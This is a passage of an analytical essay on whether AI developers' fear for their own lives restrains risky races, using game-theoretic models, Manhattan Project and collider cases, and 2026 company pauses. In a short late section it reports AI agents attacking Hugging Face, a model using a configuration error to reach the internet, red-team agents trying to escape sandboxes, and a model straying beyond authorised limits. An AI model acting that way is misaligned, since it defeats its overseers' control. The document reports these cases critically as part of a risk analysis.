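The five teams may also be worse judges than average, because people who think a project is too dangerous tend not to join it. Suppose 100 researchers could lead such a project, and ten of them wrongly believe it is safe. The other 90 find different work, so all five team leaders come from the ten. Somebody is then certain to build the machine, even though 90 of the 100 researchers judged the danger correctly.

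People who start businesses seem unusually optimistic about their own chances. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. On average, they gave other businesses like theirs about a 60% chance. Koudstaal and colleagues found that entrepreneurs were no less risk averse than other people when real rewards were at stake, so many founders may take large risks because they underestimate them.

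The owners had already committed their money when they answered, and some may have talked themselves into confidence afterwards. This is motivated reasoning, in which people scrutinize unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence. An inventor who has spent ten years on a machine can do this without lying. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes a fatal machine 10% of the time. If the machine fails, she suspects a fault in the test and runs it again, and if it passes, she stops. If she allows herself five attempts, a fatal machine has a 41% chance of passing, the same as with five independent teams. Fear of death gives her a good reason to test honestly, but it only helps if she notices that she repeats the test only when the machine fails.

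The heads of AI companies sound less cheerful than the business owners when they talk about catastrophe. Besides the estimates from Legg (5% to 50%) and Hubinger (above 10%), there is Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go very badly, which need not mean extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 5–10% in the survey that Grace cites. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, so both of its figures may have changed a lot since.

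The public also seems worried. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, cites a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity someday. In a Pew poll from February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. An AI agent found these figures for the essay, so they are second-hand.

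These questions differ too much to support a ranking, and reporters are more likely to quote the developers who worry. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that people build AI because they think it is safe. A better guess is that developers, like the business owners, are optimistic about themselves compared with others. A founder can believe both that AI has a 25% chance of ending badly and that it is much safer in her hands than in anyone else's.

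### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each party in such a situation should become reluctant enough to act alone that the group no longer acts too often.

The easiest way to catch a mistaken estimate is for the teams to compare their evidence before anyone acts. If four teams have found a fatal flaw, the fifth would probably want to know about it. But the evidence may be dangerous to share, for example if it includes instructions for making a weapon, and people often disagree even after seeing the same facts.

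A team can also correct its estimate without talking to anyone, by asking when its decision would matter. Suppose half of all such machines are fatal, half are safe, and each of five teams judges wrongly 10% of the time in either direction. A team that finds its machine safe would normally put the risk at 10%. But if any other team also finds it safe, somebody will launch it anyway. Her team's choice matters only if the other four have found it dangerous, and the chances of that are

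- 0.1 × 0.9^4 = 6.6% if the machine is fatal and her team is wrong,
- 0.9 × 0.1^4 = 0.009% if the machine is safe and the other four are wrong.

In the only case where she makes a difference, she is 729 times as likely to be wrong as right.

If all five teams reasoned this way and held back, nobody would ever launch even a safe machine. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest a milder correction, in which each party requires a higher estimated benefit before acting. In their example, each party should require a benefit of about half the typical error if there are two parties, and about the full typical error if there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the curse afflicts people who ignore what their position implies and is not a flaw in group action as such. This is right in theory, but few people are able or willing to do the calculation, which also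 requires a good guess about how many other teams there are.

The remaining option is to leave the decision to a law, a group or a single person. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse by bringing the chance of a mistake back down from 41% to 10%, although nobody would accept such a rule. A majority vote works much better. With five independent teams, at least three would have to make the same mistake, which has a 0.9% chance of happening.

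A vote among inventors fails if they are the ten optimists out of a hundred, because they would all vote to launch. Bostrom and colleagues note that such a vote is skewed because it leaves out people who could have developed the ability to act but decided against it because they thought the project was bad. They also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, but don't reach a conclusion.

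*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without permission have often benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might have done badly in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. But they reply that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failures, and that earlier societies were so hostile to dissent that a bias towards acting alone may have helped. The historical record is even less reliable as a guide to extinction risk, because nobody would have survived to record a unilateral act that killed everyone.

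### Two builders and one world

The inventors discussed so far all want the same thing. Rivals also want to beat each other, so they may go ahead even if they know exactly how large the risk is.

Grace's two-player game shows how this depends on the danger. Each player again owns ten units and can pay one to build a machine that destroys everything with probability *p*. If the world survives, a sole builder takes the other's ten units, but two builders take nothing from each other. Compared with the present, a player's expected result is

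- 0 if neither builds,
- 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1 = 9 − 20*p* if she builds alone,
- −10 if only the other player builds,
- −10*p* − 1 if both build.

If she expects the other player not to build, she should build at any risk below 45%, as in the earlier example. If she expects the other player to build, she should build at any risk below 90%, because −10*p* − 1 is then better than −10.

| Risk of destruction | She builds alone | Both build | Only the other builds | Her best choice |
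|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5 | −3 | −10 | Build, whatever the other does |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what the other does |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Refrain, whatever the other does |

When the risk of destruction is below 45%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 90% it is the suicide race. Between 45% and 90%, each player copies the other, so both refrain from building if they trust each other and both build if they don't. At every level of risk, both players do better if neither builds than if both do. The difference grows from one unit at zero risk to 11 when destruction is certain.

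In the middle range, a player should refrain if she thinks the probability that the other player will refrain is above (9 − 10*p*) / (10*p*), where *p* is the risk. This threshold is 80% when the risk is 50%, and falls to 12.5% when the risk is 80%.

Grace warns that she made up the numbers. One that matters a great deal is the loss from being beaten in the race, which she sets at ten units, the same as dying. That surely exaggerates the loss for a company, or even for most countries. If the winner took only two of the loser's ten units, the players would be in a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk was below 8.3%, and neither would build if it was above 50%. A player who would merely be disappointed to lose is much easier to deter than one who thinks losing is as bad as dying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit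 risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them.

The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. Once one player builds, the risk of destruction is *p* whatever the other does, so the other weighs only the expense of building against the harm of losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point about the race to AGI, where the shared catastrophe "cancels out" of each side's calculation. This is the most serious problem for the hope that fear of death will restrain rivals. But the catastrophe cancels completely only if joining the race leaves the danger unchanged, and a second builder usually increases the danger by making the first one hurry.

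### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first AI. Each team draws its capability at random and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

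A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 minus its "enmity" if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster affects every team equally. The teams therefore cut corners even when they fully share the downside, as the coincidence argument requires.

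Each extra team weakens every team's incentive to be careful. This is clearest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A slight cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. But the team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with *n* teams the chance of that is 1/*n*. With five teams, there is a four-in-five chance that its survival depends on another team's precautions.

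The next table uses their formulas to give the probability of disaster when the gap between the most and least capable possible teams matters as much as the gap between full safety and none.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, hostility 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
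| 2 teams, hostility 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, hostility 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility both raise the risk here, but Armstrong and colleagues found one case in which adding teams lowers it. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks. If capability also matters much more than corner-cutting, a weak team seldom wins against many others. If capability counts six times as much as in the table and hostility is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

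They were more surprised to find that ignorance is always safest in their model, because a team that finds a rival close behind it cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But according to a later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, learning about rivals has two opposing effects, because states may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and compete harder. A team in the 2013 model also chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if not.

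In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can respond to each other by changing speed at any moment, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's technology runs ahead of what safety research can handle. The results fall into three ranges, like Grace's. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, the leader pauses out of self-interest until safety research catches up. In between, either pattern can sustain itself. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pausing easier to sustain. Openness does too, because a firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so when rivals can respond to each other, secrecy seems more dangerous than knowledge of each other's progress.

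*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the older result about the number of competitors. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In a small enough industry, each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above a critical size, the firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value, contrary to what the coincidence argument predicts of self-interested people.

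### How much slower the inventors themselves would go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the speed of competing AI companies with the speed that would be best for those companies if one rule bound them all. The comparison leaves out the public's losses. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4.1%.

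The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the result is not a forecast. The comparison still shows that even companies that cared only about their own prospects would all prefer to go much more slowly together. Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk to the contest for the prize and the rest to each company's neglect of the danger it creates for the others. If catastrophe at full speed were only 25% likely, the contest's share would be 44%.

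A company that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also finds that if every company published its technical discoveries immediately, all would slow to the common pace, since none could get ahead. He accepts that real companies publish late and keep some work private. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in his model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

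Some inventors describe their position in much the same way. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they can't safely slow on their own. If they mean what they say, they believe they are in Grace's middle range, where each player copies the other. However, they risk very little by saying so when nobody expects their rivals to agree.

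*Racing to Ruin* examines why agreement might fail even there. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will follow. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, or think it too likely that their rival is a fanatic who will never stop, racing forever can become self-enforcing, in which case disaster is certain. When trust is moderate, learning of a stop sooner doesn't always help, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped first.

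Experiments slightly support the idea that people race because others do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The planned tests found no effect. People chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. But analysis beyond the planned tests found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind.

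Patterns that researchers find after their planned tests fail are often due to chance, so this one needs to be replicated. Players also risked only their own winnings, and nobody knows whether people would behave the same way if they could ruin their opponent too.

### "Someone worse will"

Inventors in a race often say that if they don't build the machine, someone worse will. The claim is sometimes true, and it can turn a reckless-looking decision into a careful one. Let *r* be the risk if the inventor builds the machine, *R* the risk if her rival builds it instead, and *q* the chance that the rival would do so if she refused. Building then adds

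*r* − *qR*

to the total risk. If her machine has a 10% risk, her rival's would have a 30% risk and the rival is 80% likely to build it, refusing leaves a risk of 24%. By building hers first she lowers the risk by 14 percentage points, provided that this really stops the rival. Her own life is safer, and so is everyone else's.

If the rival is only 20% likely to build, refusing leaves a risk of 6%, and building adds 4 percentage points. If the rival would be exactly as careful as she is, refusing can never increase the risk. "Someone else will" is therefore a weaker claim than "someone worse will". It can reduce her share of the blame, because her choice changes little, but it can't make building the safer option.

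Competition can still make building the technology the selfish choice, as it did for the researcher with an offer from OpenAI. AI Impacts adds that it gives even people who would have refused if the decision were theirs alone a reason to build.

Even when someone else would build the technology anyway, they would often build it later. Suppose the rival is equally careful and certain to build, but two years behind, and safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. A 20% risk today would fall to about 16% by the time the rival launched. An inventor who says that refusing makes no difference would then be overlooking a reduction in risk of nearly 4 percentage points, and two more years of life for everyone before the risk is taken.

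An inventor who joins a race still has a rival, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Suppose the rival's machine would carry a 30% risk if he worked alone. If the careful inventor joins in, she has an even chance of beating him, but the competition makes both of them hurry, which raises her risk from 10% to 20% and his from 30% to 45%. The average risk is then 32.5%, which is higher than the 30% if she had not joined.

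A player with a worse rival might do more good by helping him to be careful than by racing him. In one of Grace's more elaborate models, the opponent puts all his effort into speed. A player who puts all hers into safety gives up any chance of winning, and her research is only half as useful to him as it is to her. Her best choice is still to work entirely on safety, because getting the likely winner halfway to full safety is worth more than a chance to win with an unsafe machine. Grace doesn't claim much for the model, and its answer depends on numbers she chose, but it does refute the assumption that a worse rival automatically makes racing the right response. She also suspects that people overrate the benefit of having someone with their own values in charge. The good intentions of the person who switches on the machine hardly matter if nobody can control it.

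The argument is especially tempting for people who share the business owners' kind of optimism. Suppose each of five inventors thinks that her own machine would carry a 10% risk and that any of the other four would carry 30%. At most one of them can be right about all five machines, and each will assume that she is the one. If every machine actually carries 10%, no inventor's machine is more dangerous than another's, so the argument gives none of them a reason to build. If every machine carries 30%, all five build because they mistakenly believe they are protecting the world.

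An inventor who builds only because of a worse rival should behave differently from one who would have built anyway. She should welcome a rule that binds them both, share her safety research with him, and use any lead she gains to slow down. Above all, she should stop if he turns out not to be a threat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat at first vowed to tell nobody that a uranium bomb might be possible. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared Germany was building one, and so helped start Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project.

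## How inventors have behaved when they saw a risk of catastrophe

Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project after he left. Some of them had already considered a danger far worse than a German bomb. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested to a small group at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse, as hydrogen does in the sun. If the reaction spread, it would burn the whole atmosphere and kill everyone, including the people who had built the bomb.

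### Igniting the atmosphere

Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton recalled in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that they agreed nobody should make the bomb unless calculations firmly showed that it could not ignite the air or the sea. He wrote that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

Hot nitrogen releases energy when its nuclei fuse, but it also loses energy, mainly through radiation from electrons passing near the nuclei. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found that Teller had relied on unjustified assumptions. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), after the United States had already exploded several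 atomic bombs. They found that the losses exceed the gains at any temperature, so the reaction would die out. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and rested on little experimental data.

The best-known version of the story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account because the calculations had shown that ignition was impossible and had not produced a probability. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or he may have picked a figure to convey how small the danger was.

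Even if nobody used the three-in-a-million figure in 1942, it shows how little a selfish person would care about such a risk. At today's rates, an American has a three-in-a-million chance of dying on the road about every eleven days. In a world of 2.3 billion people, the same chance of extinction amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths. A narrowly selfish director would have no reason to set such a strict limit on a project that might win a war, so if Compton did set one, he was thinking of other people.

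The physicists were not always careful with their own lives. In 1946 Louis Slotin demonstrated at Los Alamos how a plutonium core approaches a chain reaction. He knew the danger, because the same core had already killed his colleague Harry Daghlian, but he used a screwdriver to hold apart the two halves of a metal shell around it. The screwdriver slipped, and he died of radiation sickness nine days later.

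By July 1945 the physicists could joke about igniting the atmosphere. Hours before Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, Enrico Fermi took bets on whether it would destroy the world, according to the history *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people.

Germany had surrendered in May, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain the Trinity test. The war with Japan continued, and President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam. If Groves had postponed the test, Truman would have begun the talks without knowing whether he had an atomic bomb. The project was secret, so almost nobody outside it could object.

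The physicists who built the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculations and became convinced that it could not. Fear for themselves and concern for others would both have led them to do this, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. Rivalry explains why they built the bomb, but there is little evidence that it made them accept a risk of ignition they believed was real.

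They may have been too confident in their calculations. Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that American weapon designers later made a serious error about fusion. They expected the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would hardly react.

The Germans considered the danger too. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star, but joked that scientists might set the globe on fire some day and that he "would certainly not live to see it". If Speer remembered this correctly, Hitler was less troubled by the danger because he expected to die before it happened.

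### Particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York smashed gold nuclei together to study matter as it was just after the Big Bang. In 1999, the year before it opened, newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the Earth. One scenario involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks. If a strangelet were stable and had a negative charge, it might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until the whole planet was strange matter.

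Brookhaven's director asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek to review the danger. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, physicists at the European laboratory CERN, published a separate review the same year.

Both groups looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years with at least as much energy as the collider produced, without destroying it. The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet made this way would hit the Moon at great speed and might break up, while one from a collider could emerge slowly and survive. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that hit one another in empty space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually fall into stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. Dar's group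 concluded that the collider's chance of causing a disaster was below 2 in 100 million.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that such limits are not small when everybody might die. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million amounts to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review allowed 60,000 expected deaths. These were upper limits, and the true risk could be zero. The Brookhaven reviewers also had theoretical reasons, which they found convincing, for ruling out a disaster. Kent was criticising people who thought the limits were reassuring by themselves, as the reviewers did at first.

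The table shows why fear for one's own life is a poor safeguard against small risks. It uses the world population at the time and assumes that a person values her life at $10 million.

| Chance of extinction | What avoiding it is worth to her | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 million (the limit from Dar and colleagues) | $0.20 | 120 |
| 3 in a million (the limit attributed to Compton) | $30 | 6,900 |
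| 1 in 100,000 (Brookhaven's most cautious limit) | $100 | 60,000 |
| 10% (for comparison with AI) | $1 million | 800 million |

A physicist who has waited ten years for the collider would not give it up to avoid a personal risk valued at 20 cents. Yet 120 lives at $10 million each are worth $1.2 billion, about twice what the collider cost to build. Other people faced the same danger but had much less to gain. If the risk had been as high as the limit, physicists' self-interest would have led them to run an experiment that was probably bad for everyone else.

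Kent compared the limits with safety policy elsewhere. To match the rules for radiation hazards, he argued, the risk of catastrophe should be no more than about 1 in 10^15 a year, even if future generations count for nothing. This standard seems too strict to apply literally, because no calculation is that reliable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg make the general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, one such report in 1,000 contains a serious error, and a report with an error leaves a true risk of 1 in 10,000. The errors alone then contribute

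1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million,

which is a hundred times the risk that the report states. The possibility of error is a good reason to prefer evidence such as the survival of the Moon, which does not depend on a long chain of theory. It is also a reason to have outsiders check the work.

Brookhaven relied mostly on insiders to assess the risk. Kent notes that theoretical physicists and administrators chose the criteria for going ahead, without the public or professionals in risk management. Busza, one of the reviewers, led one of the collider's experiments. This doesn't make the review wrong, and the collider ran from 2000 until early 2026 without causing a catastrophe. The physicists went ahead because they thought the danger was imaginary. The director commissioned the review after the danger had become a public controversy, so outside pressure explains the review better than physicists'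 fear for their own lives does.

### Genetic engineering

Biologists went further than the physicists and stopped some of their work. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

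By 1974 researchers had much easier ways to join DNA from different species. Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that July asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer both signed it, although they had developed the main technique and had more to lose from a delay than almost anyone.

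About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most research on recombinant DNA, with precautions that matched the danger. The precautions for riskier experiments included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into official guidelines in 1976.

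The scientists feared an epidemic rather than extinction, and could not say how likely it was. Laboratory workers would probably have caught any new disease first, so fear for themselves may have played a larger part in their caution than it did at Brookhaven. Lawyers at the conference warned that they could face expensive lawsuits if someone fell ill. Many also hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians from doing it. They might still have paused without these pressures, since Berg had put off his own experiment years earlier, when few people outside his field knew of it.

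They also gave up relatively little, because the full moratorium lasted about seven months and almost nobody was making money from the technique yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first major company to use it, in 1976. The pause might have been much harder to arrange after investors had paid for factories.

The biologists are the clearest example here of rivals agreeing to wait, but they did not ask the public what risk was acceptable. The organisers also left biological weapons and altering human genes off the agenda. Later experience suggested that the biologists had overestimated the danger of most of the experiments, so the moratorium may have prevented little harm. It was still reasonable, because nobody knew this at the time and a delay of seven months was a small sacrifice.

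Grace includes the moratorium in a list of valuable technologies that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons. Her list also includes human cloning and the genetic modification of people. Countries barely pursue either, even though they have no formal agreement and might gain a competitive advantage. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Much of inventors' restraint in that field is due to law and public disapproval.

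### Expecting catastrophe and building AI

Some leaders in AI have estimated a risk of catastrophe far higher than any the physicists at Brookhaven discussed. At a 10% risk, the selfish inventor in the table would pay $1 million to be safe, so the risk of her own death should begin to affect her decisions. These leaders' reasons for continuing are therefore a better test than Brookhaven of the argument that inventors' interests coincide with humanity's.

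In June 2015 Sam Altman told a conference that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. SIEPR reports that he did not appear to be joking, and that he then announced he had funded a company for "AI safety research", which it identifies as OpenAI. Taken literally, the remark means he expected to enjoy many good years before the disaster. But it is only one remark, and Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. If that was true, he was not simply looking forward to making his own fortune.

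Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made today's AI possible, was franker about why he continued his work. *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* article, quotes him as saying that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", although he expected governments to misuse the technology. In 2023, aged 75, he left Google to speak freely about the danger. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He has since estimated a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within about 30 years.

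Curiosity explains Geoffrey Hinton's career better than any calculation about his own survival. He admitted that it was an excuse to say someone else would have done the work if he hadn't, which makes his account more believable than most. Leaving Google was a sacrifice, but a smaller one for a famous man of 75 than it would have been for a researcher early in their career.

Dario Amodei has written the most about his own motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He argues that if his company stayed out of AI development, people would lose those benefits or authoritarian governments would control AI.

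The wish to cure disease, which is partly selfish, is a stronger reason to build AI eventually than to build it quickly. A selfish person in his early forties, with an ordinary chance of dying each year, should wait until the risk of AI killing him is about 2%, if research cuts that risk by a tenth annually. Amodei puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%. That includes outcomes short of death, but unless they make up nearly all of the 25%, his own survival is a reason for him to slow down. The explanation for why he kept building has to involve rivals, the patients who would die during a delay, or his belief that he can make AI safer.

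He emphasises the last of these in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that developers' choices change the chance of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices persuaded them to join Anthropic.

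He is right about the dice, and any sensible model of the decision allows for his point, but care can reduce a risk without reducing it enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that its best safety practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei partly agrees, since he accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

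He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI said in November that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Such promises require little of a company until it has to keep them, and the company itself decides when the condition has been met.

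### Promises and pauses in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the clearest case of rivalry changing a company's policy, because the new rule made the pause depend on how close Anthropic's rivals were.

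In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees usually give up less by signing a letter than by resigning. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". That phrase fits both fear for himself and concern for others. But one researcher's resignation does little to reduce his own risk of dying, so he more likely gave up his job out of concern for others.

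The most alarming accident so far also happened in July, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In his first essay, published in September, Amodei said he wanted to slow down because of this attack and because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement.

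Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He writes that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight". In the timing formula, this means a year of research now removes much more risk than before, so even a selfish developer should be more willing to wait. The argument is good, but it also suits his company, which trailed OpenAI in 2023 and was among the leaders by 2026, when a general slowdown would hurt it less.

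OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack. It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

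Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and there is no reason to doubt it. But legal and commercial pressure would probably have been enough to produce these decisions, even from an executive who did not fear death. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue. Customers also don't want a model that does things they haven't allowed.

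Anthropic's delay is harder to explain in this way. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to make the model's behaviour safer and protect it better against theft. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

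*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company promised a further experiment, in which it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 others are following. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

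By a rough calculation, a delay like this does little for the person who orders it. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Six weeks of research then cuts the risk to about 19.76%. To a founder who values his life at $10 million, that is worth about $24,000. Across eight billion people, it saves about 19 million lives on average. A selfish founder would hardly slow a leading AI company for $24,000, or even for a hundred times as much. If the delay was as costly as Amodei says, then either he cares about other people's lives or he expects a commercial or political benefit.

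Such a benefit is possible. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. New shareholders might punish a company that falls behind, but they would also suffer if one of its models caused a scandal. A company that already takes precautions may gain from laws that force its rivals to take them too, and Amodei proposed such laws in the same essay. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions were building in Washington, where the balance of power was about to shift. None of this shows that Amodei was insincere, but it makes the delay weaker evidence of his motives than it would have been if nobody had heard about it.

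Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company should pause when it finds a problem, and said Meta had done this by delaying its AI agent, Muse. WOWO's *Zuckerberg says AI companies should set their own pace on safety* reports that the delay lasted several months. That is longer than either OpenAI's September pause or Anthropic's delay. He gave commercial reasons for expecting companies to be careful. He wrote that people won't want agents that disobey them, and WOWO reports that he also pointed to companies' liability for harm.

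Like Huang's reassurance, this explains why a company would hold back a faulty product. It addresses much less of the danger that worries Amodei, because a company can delay a release while it continues to train more powerful systems.

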